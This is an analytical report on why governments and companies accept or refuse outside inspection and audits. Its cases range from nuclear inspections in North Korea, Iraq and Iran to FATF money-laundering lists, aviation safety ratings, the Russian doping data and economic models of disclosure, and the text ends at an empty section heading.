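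The inspectors never saw the two sites. In 1994, after considering sanctions and air strikes, the United States signed the Agreed Framework with North Korea. North Korea froze its plutonium plants and let the IAEA confirm that they were idle. In return, it was to get two power reactors and regular deliveries of fuel oil, and it could put off the special inspection until the reactor project was well advanced. North Korea accepted a limit on future production and let inspectors check it, but kept them from learning about its past production. The freeze lasted until North Korea expelled the inspectors in December 2002. When it left the treaty the next month, it argued that it did not have to wait another three months because only one day of its 1993 notice remained.

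### The empty American chair in Geneva

The United States took part in the Universal Periodic Review in 2010, 2015 and 2020. The 2020 review came during President Donald Trump's first term, after his administration had left the Human Rights Council, so leaving the Council had not previously meant refusing the review. In 2025 his second administration announced that it would not attend. On 7 November, the date set for the review, the Council's president noted the American delegation's absence, and members passed a decision on "non-cooperation" that urged the United States to return and moved its review to 2026.

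TRT World's *US becomes second country, after Israel, to boycott mandatory rights review* reports that China and Cuba spoke against the American absence. The State Department answered that the United States would not take lectures on human rights from Council members such as Venezuela, China and Sudan. American allies had less reason to complain, and one Western diplomat called the absence "a blessing in disguise for nervous NATO allies" because they would not have to comment on Trump's record.

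On 10 November 2026 the United States again did not attend its UN human rights review. According to ABC Color's *La ONU reprocha a EEUU su negativa a someterse a su examen* (2026), the session was meant to last hours but ended within minutes, and only the Netherlands, Cuba and Spain spoke. The State Department told Reuters that it did not recognise the Human Rights Council's authority. dpa-AFX's *US Declines To Take Part In UN Human Rights Review* (2026) reports that the Council adopted a decision by consensus regretting the "continued non-cooperation" and set a third date, in the second half of January 2027.

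No state had previously missed its review twice. Israel, the only state to have missed one before, returned within a year, in 2013, after its allies combined warnings with inducements. The United States is harder to pressure because its allies have less to offer it than it has to offer them.

The Council's rules also favour an absent state, because the Council can't hold a review unless the government takes part. Human Rights Watch's *US Failure to Undergo UN Rights Review Should Not be Tolerated* (2026) proposes a way round this that wouldn't need American consent. The Council would ask the UN high commissioner for human rights for a briefing on the United States in March 2027, with testimony from victims and civil society groups. The group also warns that other governments may come to treat the review as optional if the absence has no consequences. By December 2026, none had followed the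 United States in boycotting an entire review.

### Japan and the whaling commission

A government that dislikes an international body can also leave it. The International Whaling Commission has suspended commercial whaling since 1986, but Japan went on hunting in the Antarctic under an exemption for scientific research. Australia challenged this at the International Court of Justice, which ruled in 2014 that Japan's programme did not qualify as research. Japan skipped one season and then returned with a smaller catch. After the commission voted down Japan's proposal to allow some commercial hunting, Japan left in 2019 and resumed commercial whaling in its own waters.

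When Japan left the International Whaling Commission, it stopped hunting in the Antarctic, where its critics most wanted it to stop. Their criticism may have had little to do with this. Japan had legally justified the Antarctic hunt under an exemption available only to members, and it would have found whaling on the high seas hard to defend from outside the commission.

### Nuclear weapons that nobody used

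No government has used a nuclear weapon in war since the United States bombed Nagasaki in August 1945. The political scientist Nina Tannenwald argues in *The Nuclear Taboo* (2007) that fear of retaliation cannot fully explain this. The United States did not use nuclear weapons against North Vietnam, or against Iraq in 1991, although neither country had any. Tannenwald uses records of American decisions to show that officials came to see the bomb as different in kind from other weapons. In 1953 President Dwight Eisenhower and his secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, agreed that they would somehow have to destroy the taboo around it. This is good evidence for Tannenwald's argument, because the two men felt constrained by a taboo they did not believe in.

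In *The Tradition of Non-Use of Nuclear Weapons* (2009), T. V. Paul argues that leaders held back largely because using the bomb would have damaged their country's reputation and set a dangerous precedent. He calls this restraint a tradition rather than a taboo, and argues that such a tradition is easier to break.

Daryl Press, Scott Sagan and Benjamin Valentino tested whether Americans regard nuclear weapons as unthinkable. In their survey experiments, published as *Atomic Aversion* (2013), support for a nuclear strike on a terrorist laboratory rose as the conventional alternative became less likely to succeed. Sagan and Valentino later asked about a hypothetical war with Iran in which a nuclear attack would kill 100,000 civilians but spare 20,000 American soldiers, and most respondents approved of the attack. These results weaken the idea that voters stop leaders from using the bomb. They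 are weaker evidence about how presidents and their advisers would act, since those officials know they would have to face the consequences of the precedent.

Whichever explanation is right, the norm works without inspectors because no government could hide a nuclear attack.

### The halt in nuclear testing

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 takes effect only when 44 named countries have ratified it, and nine have not. The United States, China, Iran, Egypt and Israel have signed but not ratified, while India, Pakistan and North Korea have not signed, according to The Korea Times' *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty* (2026). Russia revoked its ratification in 2023. Members cannot send inspectors to the site of a suspected explosion until the treaty is in force, and even then 30 of the 51 states on its executive council would have to agree.

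Nuclear testing has nearly stopped despite the holdouts. Lendon (2026), in *Good news*, counts 2,055 tests since 1945, about half of them American. Fewer than a dozen have taken place since the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty opened for signature. North Korea carried out six of those, including the most recent, in September 2017. By January 2026, the world had gone longer without a nuclear explosion than at any other time since 1945.

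Self-interest, as well as moral disapproval, helps explain the halt in nuclear testing. American scientists have data from 1,030 tests, compared with China's 45. Experts told Losey (2025), in *Experts*, that if the United States resumed testing, other countries would follow and get a chance to catch up. The United States therefore benefits from a general halt even if it doesn't care about the norm against testing.

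India's restraint is harder to explain by self-interest of this kind. Some Indian scientists doubt that the hydrogen bomb India tested in 1998 worked as well as the government claimed, and further tests could settle the question. But in 2008 other countries opened civilian nuclear trade to India after it repeated its promise not to test, so a test would put that trade at risk. Disapproval probably shaped the terms of that bargain, but it was not the only reason India kept it.

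The Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties also obliges a state that has signed a treaty not to defeat the treaty's purpose before ratifying, unless the state has made clear that it does not intend to join. Trump's first administration announced that it would not seek ratification, which may have released the United States from this duty.

On 30 October 2025 Trump said he had told the Defense Department to start testing nuclear weapons "on an equal basis" with Russia and China, which he accused of testing in secret. Both deny it. The following week President Vladimir Putin directed the Russian military to begin preparations, though his deputy foreign minister said Russia would test only if the United States tested first, according to AP's *Head of organization overseeing nuclear test ban treaty issues warning* (2026). Türkiye Gazetesi's *ABD'den nükleer test hamlesi! Yerin 300 metre altında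 patlattılar* reports that by October 2026 the American government had still not said clearly whether it would resume explosive tests. The halt has held so far, but each side now openly makes its restraint conditional on the other's.

### Landmines inside and outside the treaty

The United States never joined the 1997 Mine Ban Treaty, arguing that it needed anti-personnel mines to defend South Korea. Yet it last used them on any scale in 1991, in Iraq and Kuwait, and has laid only one since, in Afghanistan in 2002, according to the Stimson Center's *Biden's Disturbing Legacy on Landmines*. It also stopped producing them and paid for more mine clearance than any other country. *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty* (Abramson, 2026) lists the mines the United States gave Ukraine in 2024 as the only exception to its halt on transfers.

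No foreign inspectors enforced this restraint, and the treaty has no standing inspectorate for the United States to refuse. The restraint was American policy, which each president could rewrite. In 2020 Trump allowed the use of self-destructing mines anywhere in the world, and in 2022 President Joe Biden limited use to the Korean peninsula again. On 2 December 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth reversed Biden's approach in a memo that ordered staff to recommend a new policy within 90 days. The Daily Herald's *Hegseth reverses land mine policy to allow use of controversial weapon* quotes the argument that mines would act as a "force multiplier" and reports that the new policy was to lift geographic limits.

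In March 2026, during the war with Iran, photographs showed American air-dropped mines near Iranian villages. Human Rights Watch's *Letter to Secretary Hegseth on US Landmines in Iran* (2026) identifies them as anti-vehicle mines, which the treaty does not ban, but notes that the system that scatters them is also designed to drop anti-personnel mines. The campaigners who compile the yearly *Landmine Monitor* list the United States only as a possible user.

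Some of the treaty's own members have abandoned restraint more openly. Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland gave notice of withdrawal between June and August 2025, citing the threat from Russia. All five left, the first countries ever to do so, despite criticism that came mostly from friendly governments and respected institutions. Human Rights Watch's *Landmines* (2025) reports that at least 22 member states, the International Committee of the Red Cross and more than 100 Nobel laureates expressed concern. At the members' meeting that December, New Zealand, speaking also for four Latin American countries, complained that the final report's expression of "regret" was too weak.

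Poland intends to buy almost 15 million mines from its own manufacturers, according to The National's *Landmine casualties hit five-year high as refugees return to Syria* (2026). That is more than a quarter of the 55 million that members of the Mine Ban Treaty have ever destroyed. Ukraine could not legally withdraw while at war, so it declared the treaty suspended, which the text does not allow, and has since made and used mines.

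The norm against landmines still has support. Lebanon joined the treaty in May 2026, during a conflict, and Human Rights Watch's *Landmines* (2026) counts 162 members, of which 157 report having no stockpile. But the prospect of a Russian invasion mattered more to the five states that left than criticism from friendly governments.

Treaty members also had to give six months' notice before leaving, which gave critics time to argue. But the United States ended its restraint with an internal memo that became public only when *The Washington Post* obtained it, more than two weeks later.

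### Why restraint can be easier to obtain than access

Other governments can detect a nuclear explosion or a minefield without entering the country, so they can credit a government that stops testing or laying mines. That government gives up only the activity itself, whereas one that admits inspectors may also expose secrets unrelated to the norm.

Suppose, using invented figures, that a government loses 10 units from criticism if it continues an activity, 4 if it gives the activity up, and a further 7 in exposed secrets if it admits inspectors. If it stops but refuses inspectors, critics relent only as far as they can see that it has stopped. Criticism falls by 90 per cent if the activity is visible from outside, but by only 10 per cent if it is hidden.

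| The government's choice | Cost if the activity is visible | Cost if the activity is hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Carry on | 10 | 10 |
| Stop, but refuse inspectors | 4 + 1 = 5 | 4 + 9 = 13 |
| Stop and admit inspectors | 4 + 7 = 11 | 4 + 7 = 11 |

The government gives up the visible activity without admitting inspectors, but it continues the hidden one because nobody would believe it had stopped. If criticism doubles to 20, admitting inspectors becomes the least burdensome choice for the hidden activity, at 11. For the visible activity, restraint without review is still less burdensome, at 6. Better protection for secrets can work as well as more criticism. If it reduced the burden of inspection from 7 to 4, the government would admit inspectors for the hidden activity even at the original level of criticism, because the total burden would be only 8.

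Nuclear testing fits this pattern best. Robert Floyd, who heads the organisation that prepares for the test-ban treaty, says its monitoring stations can detect even a fairly small nuclear explosion anywhere in the world. The exception is an explosion in a large underground cavity. In an ordinary underground test, the rock packed around the device carries the shock outwards, but the air in a cavity cushions the blast. In 1966 American scientists set off a small nuclear device in Mississippi, in a cavity that an earlier test had left in a salt dome, and found that the cavity weakened the seismic signal about seventyfold. At that rate, a blast of 5,000 tons would produce the same signal as an ordinary one of about 70 tons. Türkiye Gazetesi reports that in 2026 the United States set off chemical explosives in a cavity some 300 metres under Nevada to learn how to recognise such tests.

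The current accusations concern faint explosions like these. The US government believes a blast at China's Lop Nur test site may have been nuclear and has published data on it. Inspectors might settle the question, but neither country has ratified the treaty that would allow inspections. When a state shows restraint but refuses review, other governments are reassured that it isn't conducting large tests but still argue about whether it is conducting small ones.

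North Korea's conduct in 1994 fits this pattern too. Satellite images could show whether its reactor was running, so the government had little to lose by letting inspectors confirm the freeze. The waste sites, however, held information that satellites could not provide.

The landmine cases show that visibility is not enough to keep restraint in place. Minefields are no harder to see than they were in 1997, but after 2022 the danger of going without mines grew for the countries bordering Russia until it outweighed the harm of being criticized.

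The United States stayed away from the Universal Periodic Review in Geneva because the State Department objected to the judges. Secrecy does not explain this absence either, since taking part would have exposed almost nothing that newspapers had not already printed. Better protection for secrets will not bring back a government that refuses review because it objects to the judges.

Critics had no equivalent restraint to ask of China. Investigators wanted to know what had happened in Wuhan in 2019, and they couldn't learn that from any change in China's later conduct. Later restraint by North Korea likewise couldn't account for the plutonium it had already made. Restraint can't replace a review of past events, so these disputes may be among the hardest to resolve without access.

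Israel admitted visitors to Dimona while it built its bomb, and later apparently promised not to test it. Washington could check that promise from a distance. In 1979 an American satellite recorded a double flash over the ocean south of Africa, the usual signature of a nuclear explosion in the air. A White House panel of scientists concluded that it was probably not a nuclear test, but others have suspected ever since that Israel conducted one.

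## Does pressure work better with economic penalties or force behind it?

Economic penalties fail more often than they succeed. Gary Hufbauer and colleagues, in *Economic Sanctions Reconsidered* (2007), examined 204 episodes and judged about a third at least partly successful. Robert Pape had already reviewed 40 successes claimed in an earlier edition and, in *Why Economic Sanctions Do Not Work* (1997), accepted only five. He argued that military force had settled 18 of the others. Both counts probably miss many governments that gave in to a threat before anyone imposed a penalty.

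Most of those penalties were meant to win large concessions, such as a troop withdrawal or a change of government. Admitting reviewers is usually a smaller concession, and in banking, air travel and sport it has become a condition of access to a market or a competition.

### How banks enforce the money-laundering rules

The G7 countries set up the Financial Action Task Force (FATF) in 1989 to write rules against money laundering. After the attacks of September 2001 it added rules against the financing of terrorism. FATF has no treaty behind it and cannot fine anyone. Zerden (2022), in *Demystifying the Financial Action Task Force*, gives it 39 members and 65 staff, but more than 200 economies follow its rules through regional bodies. It enforces them in five steps:

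1. Experts from other governments compare a country's laws with FATF's 40 recommendations, spend about two weeks there questioning officials and banks, and publish ratings.
2. A country with too many failing ratings normally gets a year to improve. A country that stays outside the regional bodies or blocks publication of its report can face the same procedure, so it cannot escape by refusing review.
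3. If the country makes too little progress, FATF names it. The "grey list" is for countries that have promised to fix their faults by agreed deadlines, and the "black list" is for those with serious faults that are not cooperating.
4. Banks risk large fines from their own regulators if they handle criminal money, so they rate customers partly by country. They may question clients from a listed country more closely, delay their payments, charge them more or drop them.
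5. Local banks and firms lose business and press their government to comply. After it has carried out its plan, assessors visit again and FATF removes it from the list.

The lists change often. In June 2026, FATF added Bosnia and Herzegovina and Iraq to the grey list and removed Algeria and Namibia, according to *Jurisdictions under increased monitoring* (2026) from New Zealand's Department of Internal Affairs.

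FATF does not ask banks to cut off countries on the grey list. It has called for countermeasures, such as restricting transactions, only against Iran and North Korea. But national regulators pass the grey list on with their own advice. In *Financial Action Task Force Public Statement on list of Jurisdictions* (2026), the Securities Commission of The Bahamas encouraged firms to consider the list when assessing customers, while noting that FATF did not ask for extra checks. The Bahamas was on the grey list from 2018 to 2020.

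This makes the grey list a borderline economic penalty. FATF does not close any markets, and each bank acts to protect itself, but governments wrote the rules that make banks cautious.

### Did the list change laws?

The political scientist Julia Morse called this process market enforcement in *Blacklists, Market Enforcement, and the Global Regime to Combat Terrorist Financing* (2019). She compared how quickly listed and unlisted countries adopted comprehensive laws against financing terrorism. About 20 countries had such laws in 2009, and more than 100 had them roughly six years later.

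FATF's procedure is useful for this comparison because a fixed number of failing ratings makes a country eligible for listing, which leaves powerful members less room to protect their friends. Zerden reports Morse's finding that at least 18 official American allies have been listed.

In a talk at the UCLA Burkle Center, Morse said that an unlisted country had about a 25 per cent chance of having a strong law after 60 months, while almost every listed country had one. She also said that listed countries were eight times more likely to adopt one. These figures roughly agree if she meant that listed countries adopted strong laws eight times as fast. If 75 per cent of unlisted countries still lack a strong law after 60 months, the share of listed countries without one would be 0.75 to the eighth power, or about 10 per cent.

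None of the listed countries had a strong law in 2009, compared with about 20 per cent of those that FATF never listed, so the listed countries' progress is not just a continuation of earlier reforms. But listing also brought a written plan, deadlines and regular questioning by FATF. Unlisted countries faced less of this, and Germany and Brazil took longer to pass comprehensive laws than many listed countries did. The difference in progress between the two groups therefore reflects the plan, deadlines, questioning and embarrassment as well as the banks' response.

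Morse's evidence for the banks' role is that countries where cross-border banking mattered most complied fastest. In the Philippines, foreign bank lending changed little after the first listing but fell sharply when FATF threatened a worse listing. Firms that handle money sent home by workers abroad then lobbied for reform. Turkey fits the theory less well because the threat to its banks was not enough. It had been on the list since 2010 but passed its law only in February 2013, shortly before a deadline at which FATF might have suspended its membership.

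Researchers disagree about whether FATF listing hurts economies. Morse estimated that cross-border bank liabilities, a measure of bank-to-bank lending, fell by about 14 per cent after listing. Case-Ruchala and Nance questioned this explanation in *FATF Blacklists Don't Work the Way You Think They Do* (2021) and later published a fuller test. Missing data on control variables had cut Morse's sample from 47 listed countries to ten. With all 47 included, the estimated fall was under 3 per cent and indistinguishable from zero. Case-Ruchala and Nance also found no clear loss of foreign investment or World Bank aid. Banks use many competing lists and can buy detailed information on individual clients, which is more useful to them than a country's listing.

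*Do Warnings Change Behavior?* (Lagarda and Verastegui, 2026) examines the weeks and quarters around FATF's announcements and finds that inflows of money fell by 1.3 to 2.6 per cent of quarterly GDP. For a country with an annual GDP of $40 billion, that is a loss of $130 million to $260 million in a quarter. Countries recovered only 40 to 70 per cent of the loss after delisting. *Estimating Money Laundering's Costs* (Nershi, 2024) similarly reports that the list FATF used before 2010 lowered GDP per person in some countries, but that news of major laundering cases had no significant effect.

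The two sides measured different things, and the larger sample in Case-Ruchala and Nance's test is a good reason to doubt Morse's 14 per cent figure. But a government may comply because it expects a loss, even if the actual loss is small. *Economic impact of FATF Greylisting* (2024) reports that businesses and campaigners used the threat of economic harm to press governments, and that governments used it to weaken opposition to new laws. This kind of penalty could become less effective if governments learned that it was mild.

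### Laws on paper, costs for the poor

A government can get off the list by passing a law and then enforcing it badly. Lagarda and Verastegui cite Azinge-Egbiri and colleagues, who argue that listing can trap developing countries in cycles of superficial compliance. For *Global Shell Games* (2014), Michael Findley, Daniel Nielson and Jason Sharman posed as consultants and emailed thousands of firms that set up companies for clients. FATF's rules require such firms to identify a company's real owner, but nearly half of those that replied did not ask for proper identification. Firms in tax havens, which had long been under pressure, followed the rules more often than firms in rich countries such as the United States.

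Morse did not test whether listing reduced money laundering, which is hard to measure. In her talk, she said terrorist attacks became fewer and less deadly after countries adopted comprehensive laws. She called this a correlation, since a worried government may also be taking other measures. The FATF evaluations that began in late 2025 put more weight on whether the laws work in practice.

Lagarda and Verastegui found that the loss of inflows was concentrated in emerging and developing economies, whose banks depend on a few foreign partners. A large international bank may earn less from a small, poor country than it spends checking customers there. Morse said that some Caribbean countries had gone from four or five international banks to one, and that for a time no international bank would deal with Vanuatu or Nauru. The lists are only part of the cause. Morse (2020), in *International Institutions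 and Spillover Effects*, links a wider set of bank rules adopted after 2008 to falling exports from weaker economies.

In 2024 FATF changed its criteria so that the poorest countries would normally not be a priority for listing and would get up to two years to improve. This protects them from some of the harm of listing but also weakens the pressure on them.

### Safety audits and the right to fly

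In January 1990 a Colombian airliner ran out of fuel near New York and crashed, killing 73 people. Two years later the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) began to assess whether other governments supervised their airlines properly. It checks the foreign regulator rather than each airline, including whether the regulator has enough trained inspectors. A country that meets international standards gets Category 1, and a country that does not gets Category 2. Airlines from a Category 2 country can keep their existing flights to the United States but cannot add any, and American airlines may not sell seats on those flights under their own flight numbers.

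Governments often react quickly to the prospect of a downgrade. India's cabinet approved 75 more inspectors in January 2014, days before the FAA downgraded the country anyway, and India regained Category 1 in April 2015. Mexico took from May 2021 to September 2023 to regain it, and Thailand from December 2015 to April 2025. The restriction was the same each time, so its strength cannot explain these differences. The Chayeses would point to capacity, since a regulator that wants to comply still has to find, train and pay inspectors. The FAA also gives technical help to regulators it has downgraded.

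The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the United Nations agency that writes the international safety standards, by contrast started in 1996 to offer assessments to governments that asked for them, and it kept the detailed findings confidential. In 1997 the heads of national aviation authorities called for regular, mandatory audits, which ICAO began in January 1999. In 2006 the authority heads agreed that ICAO should publish results. ICAO would name on its website any state that had not consented to publication by March 2008, so a state could no longer avoid notice by staying silent.

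Persuasion was probably not the only reason states accepted this change. ICAO imposed no penalty on those that disliked it, but by then governments had seen what an American downgrade could do, and many preferred an international auditor to an American one. Foreign governments also act on ICAO's findings. When its auditors reported serious faults in Thailand's aviation supervision in 2015, Japan and South Korea blocked new flights by Thai airlines, and ICAO did not lift its public warning until October 2017.

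Demanding access is easy in aviation. Aircraft land in other countries, where local inspectors can examine them, and a regulator's training records contain few military secrets. A government that wants its airlines to fly abroad also has no alternative world market.

### The Moscow laboratory's data

The World Anti-Doping Agency (WADA), which sets the rules against drug use in sport, suspended Russia's national anti-doping agency in November 2015 after investigators reported widespread doping. Grigory Rodchenkov, who had run the Moscow testing laboratory, then described how officials had hidden positive tests. WADA wanted the laboratory's data and stored urine samples, but Russian criminal investigators had sealed the building.

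In September 2018 WADA lifted the suspension on the condition that Russia hand over the data by the end of the year and the samples by June 2019. A WADA team came in December but left without the data, because Russian officials said its equipment lacked Russian certification. Another team copied the data in January 2019, after the deadline.

A whistleblower had given WADA a copy of the laboratory's database in 2017. When investigators compared it with the Russian version, they found that hundreds of suspicious results were missing from the Russian one. Forensic examiners found that someone had deleted and altered files in December 2018 and January 2019, and had set computer clocks back to hide when this happened. Someone had also planted messages that made it look as if Rodchenkov had extorted money from athletes. Russian officials denied tampering and blamed technical causes and outside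 access to the system.

WADA imposed four years of sanctions in December 2019, barring Russia from competing under its flag and from hosting major events. A year later the Court of Arbitration for Sport upheld the finding of deliberate alteration but cut the sanctions to two years. Many Russian athletes still competed, but without the national flag or anthem.

The access was still useful. Investigators recovered some deleted material, combined it with the whistleblower's copy and the samples, and built cases that led to sanctions against more than 200 athletes. But they detected the deception only because they had a record that Russia did not control. WADA had also given up its main leverage before checking what it would get, and the three-month deadline gave Russian officials time to prepare the files.

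### Iraq in 2002 and 2003

Iraq had been under severe economic sanctions since 1990. United Nations weapons inspectors left the country in December 1998, just before American and British air strikes. The Security Council created a new inspection body a year later, but Iraq refused to admit it for almost three years despite sanctions and criticism.

On 12 September 2002 President George W. Bush demanded at the United Nations that it act on Iraq, while American forces prepared for war. Four days later Iraq agreed to let inspectors return. In November the Security Council unanimously passed Resolution 1441, which gave inspectors immediate access to any site, including presidential palaces. Inspections began on 27 November. The Arab League and the UN secretary-general, Kofi Annan, had also urged Iraq to accept, but they had little success until invasion became a serious threat, so the threat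 was probably decisive.

The UN team had deep access in Iraq and carried out 731 inspections at 411 sites before it left in March 2003. It found that the Al Samoud 2 missile could fly further than the permitted 150 kilometres, and Iraq destroyed about 70 of these missiles under supervision. On 7 March Mohamed ElBaradei, the IAEA's director-general, reported no evidence that Iraq had revived its nuclear weapons programme. Hans Blix, who led the UN team, said the remaining work would take months.

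The invasion began on 20 March. Iraq had destroyed most of its old chemical and biological weapons in 1991 without keeping adequate records, so it could not prove they were gone. American officials treated the gaps in its account as evidence of concealment. American investigators searched the country after the invasion and found no stockpiles.

Thomas Schelling argued in *Arms and Influence* (1966) that a threat works only if it comes with an assurance, because a target that expects to be attacked whatever it does has no reason to comply. Iraq's concessions on access did not save its government. Other governments could conclude that admitting inspectors offers little protection once a stronger power has decided on war.

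### Iran before and after the strikes

In 2015 Iran accepted unusually close monitoring and limits on uranium enrichment in exchange for relief from economic sanctions. President Trump took the United States out of the agreement in 2018 and restored the sanctions. Iran then exceeded the limits, ended some of the additional monitoring in 2021 and removed IAEA cameras in 2022. Inspectors still visited its main enrichment plants regularly, so the agency can date its last estimate of the stockpile precisely.

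On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's board declared Iran in breach of its obligations. Iran announced a new enrichment plant at Isfahan the same day, and inspectors planned to visit it on 13 June. Weiss (2026) recounts in *IAEA unable to verify Iran's uranium stockpile* that Israel began bombing that morning and the inspectors never saw the plant. The United States bombed the nuclear sites at Natanz, Fordo and Isfahan on 22 June.

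Iran's parliament passed a law suspending cooperation with the IAEA, and the president put it into effect in early July. Inspectors kept some access, and Radio Farda (2025) reported in November that they had visited several undamaged sites. In September, Iran and the IAEA agreed in Cairo on steps towards wider inspections. But later that month European governments brought back the United Nations sanctions lifted under the 2015 agreement, and Iran abandoned the Cairo arrangement.

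American and Israeli strikes started another war on 28 February 2026. Inspectors visited the Bushehr power station in September, but no other facility, according to Arab News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take 'steps' towards inspections*. The IAEA's board referred Iran to the Security Council that month. In November the agency's director-general, Rafael Grossi, proposed "incremental steps" towards the inspectors' return. On 15 November Iran's deputy foreign minister, Kazem Gharibabadi, refused access to the damaged sites until Iran's conditions were met and the war ended permanently. La Nouvelle Tribune's *Nucléaire : Téhéran refuse l'accès à ses sites touchés à l'AIEA* (2026) adds that he thought the agency probably wanted to learn how well the American weapons had worked.

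His suspicion points to a real difficulty, because an inspector's report on a bombed site would show the attackers what they had missed, even if the inspector did not intend to help them. The IAEA publishes findings and also reports to a board on which the United States usually sits, so it cannot easily promise that attackers will learn nothing.

Inspectors have mainly lost track of Iran's enriched uranium. The IAEA estimated that Iran had 440.9 kilograms enriched to 60 per cent on 13 June 2025. That contains about 265 kilograms of uranium-235, and the agency counts 25 kilograms as enough for a bomb, though a simple gun-type weapon needs about twice as much. With further enrichment, the stock could therefore supply up to ten weapons. The agency does not know where the material is now or how much remains. Libnanews' *Iran* (2026) rightly notes that this is a failure of control and not evidence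 that Iran has diverted the material.

Supporters of the strikes can cite Grossi's statement to the Security Council on 28 October 2026 that the agency had seen no activity to repair or rebuild Iran's damaged facilities since June 2025. Satellite images can show whether a large plant is being rebuilt, but not how many containers of uranium are in a tunnel. The strikes may therefore have set back enrichment while making it harder to learn whether Iran was secretly building a weapon.

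Force may also lead a state to pursue weapons in secret. Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981. Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer argues in *Revisiting Osirak* (2011) that Iraq's nuclear weapons effort had lacked direction until then, and that the attack led its leaders to commit to the secret programme that inspectors then missed.

### Speed, depth, deception and exit

In an invented example, a government would lose 10 units by giving reviewers honest access, because they would find something damaging. If it deceives them and they find out, it loses the 10 units plus 5 more as punishment. With a 30 per cent chance of discovery, its expected loss from deception is 0.3 × 15 = 4.5. If it would lose only 3 by refusing access, it refuses. If a penalty raises that loss to 6, it lets the reviewers in and deceives them. Even a penalty of 20 would not make it honest, because it would still expect to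 lose less by deceiving the reviewers than by being honest.

If an independent record raises the chance of discovery to 80 per cent, deception costs the government 12. Honest access costs 10, so the government prefers it, provided that refusal also costs more than 10. Honest access therefore requires both a large penalty and a good chance of catching deception. The same would apply to rules that let only audited AI developers sell in a market. In the Moscow case the penalty was large, but Russian officials may not have known how much WADA could check.

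A target can also leave, and whether it does depends partly on what it would lose. An airline has no substitute for the American market, and a country's banks cannot easily do without dollars and euros. Iran had already lost much of its foreign trade to sanctions, so it had less to lose from further penalties.

The table compares kinds of pressure, including disapproval alone, which was slow and usually led to little access in the earlier cases. The cases also differ in many other ways, so the entries show what happened in them, not how well each kind of pressure generally works.

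| Means | Speed | Depth of access | Risk of deception | Risk of exit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disapproval alone | Nine months for Israel's human rights review; often years or never | Usually token | Moderate; a government can satisfy critics with a visible gesture | Moderate; Japan left the whaling commission |
| FATF lists | Often within five years for new laws | Real for laws, weaker for what banks do | High for enforcement, since a law is easier to pass than to apply | Low, because banks need foreign partners |
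| Aviation ratings | About one to nine years to regain the top rating | Real for the regulator's staff and rules | Low to moderate; aircraft and accidents are visible abroad | Low while airlines want foreign routes |
| Exclusion from sport | More than three years from suspension to the data | Real but corrupted | High, and proven in Moscow | Low; Russia stayed and contested the sanctions |
| Threat of force | Under three months in Iraq | Very deep | Hard to judge, as inspectors could not prove that Iraq had nothing | High if the target expects an attack anyway |
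| Force | No gain in Iran after 17 months | Lost at nearly all sites | High, because nobody can check the stockpile | High; Iran suspended cooperation within weeks |

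## What makes a company accept an outside audit it has refused?

Unlike a state, a company cannot refuse an audit on grounds of sovereignty, and its customers, investors and insurers can take their business elsewhere. If they suspect the worst of a company that turns auditors away, refusing may cost it more than the audit would. Economists developed this idea in the early 1980s. In its simplest form, it implies that nearly every firm will disclose its information without being forced to by a law or a boycott, but many firms do not.

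### Why silence should count as bad news

*The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) describes a seller who knows how many apples are in each of his boxes, which hold up to 100. He can write as little as he likes on the label, but he cannot lie, because the buyer can count the apples afterwards. If he leaves the label blank, a sensible buyer assumes that the box is empty, since a seller with three apples would have written "at least three". If he writes "at least six", the buyer assumes exactly six. The seller therefore does best to write the true number, even if he has no competitors.

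The same reasoning applies to partial audits. If a company with ten factories shows auditors two of them, outsiders should assume it picked the best two.

Milgrom (1981) reached the same result in *Good News and Bad News* for anyone who supplies facts to a decision-maker, such as a salesman facing a customer or a firm facing its regulator. The decision-maker adopts "extreme skepticism", and the other side responds by disclosing everything. This requires that communication costs nothing and that the decision-maker can detect withheld information. A shopper can see that a label is blank, but few outsiders know whether a company has an unpublished safety report or an unreleased product, and those who don't know can't hold its silence against it.

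Grossman also considered qualities that are hard to check, such as how well a car is built. A seller can offer a warranty that pays if the car breaks down, and buyers will distrust a seller who offers less than full cover. A company that refuses an audit could in principle reassure people by accepting full liability for any harm. This works only if the harm is discovered and the company can afford to pay for it.

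### The unraveling in numbers

Suppose the quality of firms' products runs evenly from 0 to 100, and buyers pay what they think a product is worth. An audit proves a firm's quality and costs it 10 in fees, staff time and exposed secrets. At first no firm has an audit, so buyers pay everyone the average, 50. A firm of quality 90 would net 80 with an audit, so it agrees to one, as does every firm above 60. The unaudited firms now run from 0 to 60, and buyers pay them only 30. Firms above 40 then agree to audits too, which lowers what buyers pay the rest. The cutoff falls to 30, then 25, then 22.5, and settles at 20.

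Algebra gives the same answer directly. Call the cutoff t. The silent firms are those below t, and their average quality is t/2. The firm exactly at the cutoff does equally well either way:

t − 10 = t/2, so t = 20.

Now suppose that half the audience naively assumes that a silent firm is average and pays it 50. The other half still pays t/2, so a silent firm receives 25 + t/4 on average:

t − 10 = 25 + t/4, so 3t/4 = 35 and t ≈ 46.7.

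Nearly half of all firms now refuse an audit. A firm of quality 40 would have accepted one if its audience were sceptical, but here it earns about 37 by refusing and 30 by accepting.

Buyers can also penalise silence itself, for instance if an insurer charges every unaudited firm a surcharge of p. With a naive share n and an audit cost c, the cutoff becomes

t = 2(c + 50n − p) / (1 + n).

| Naive share of the audience | Cost of the audit | Penalty for silence | Firms above this quality accept |
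|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 0 | 20 |
| Half | 10 | 0 | 46.7 |
| Half | 5 | 0 | 40 |
| A quarter | 10 | 0 | 36 |
| Half | 10 | 10 | 33.3 |

In this example, teaching half of the naive buyers to be suspicious gets more firms to accept the audit than halving its price does. Scepticism also lowers the penalty needed to get every firm to accept, from 35 when half the audience is naive to 10 when the whole audience is sceptical.

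These audits do not improve any product. The average price is 50 whether or not firms disclose, and when the audience is sceptical, four-fifths of firms spend 10 each on audits that move money from worse firms to better ones. In *Truthful Disclosure of Information*, Jovanovic (1982) concluded from this kind of model that a free market produces too much disclosure and that governments should not require it. He cautioned that the result seemed to depend on special assumptions, especially that firms cannot misrepresent their quality. The case for compulsory audits therefore depends on whether audits make firms behave better.

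### Laboratory players who trusted silence

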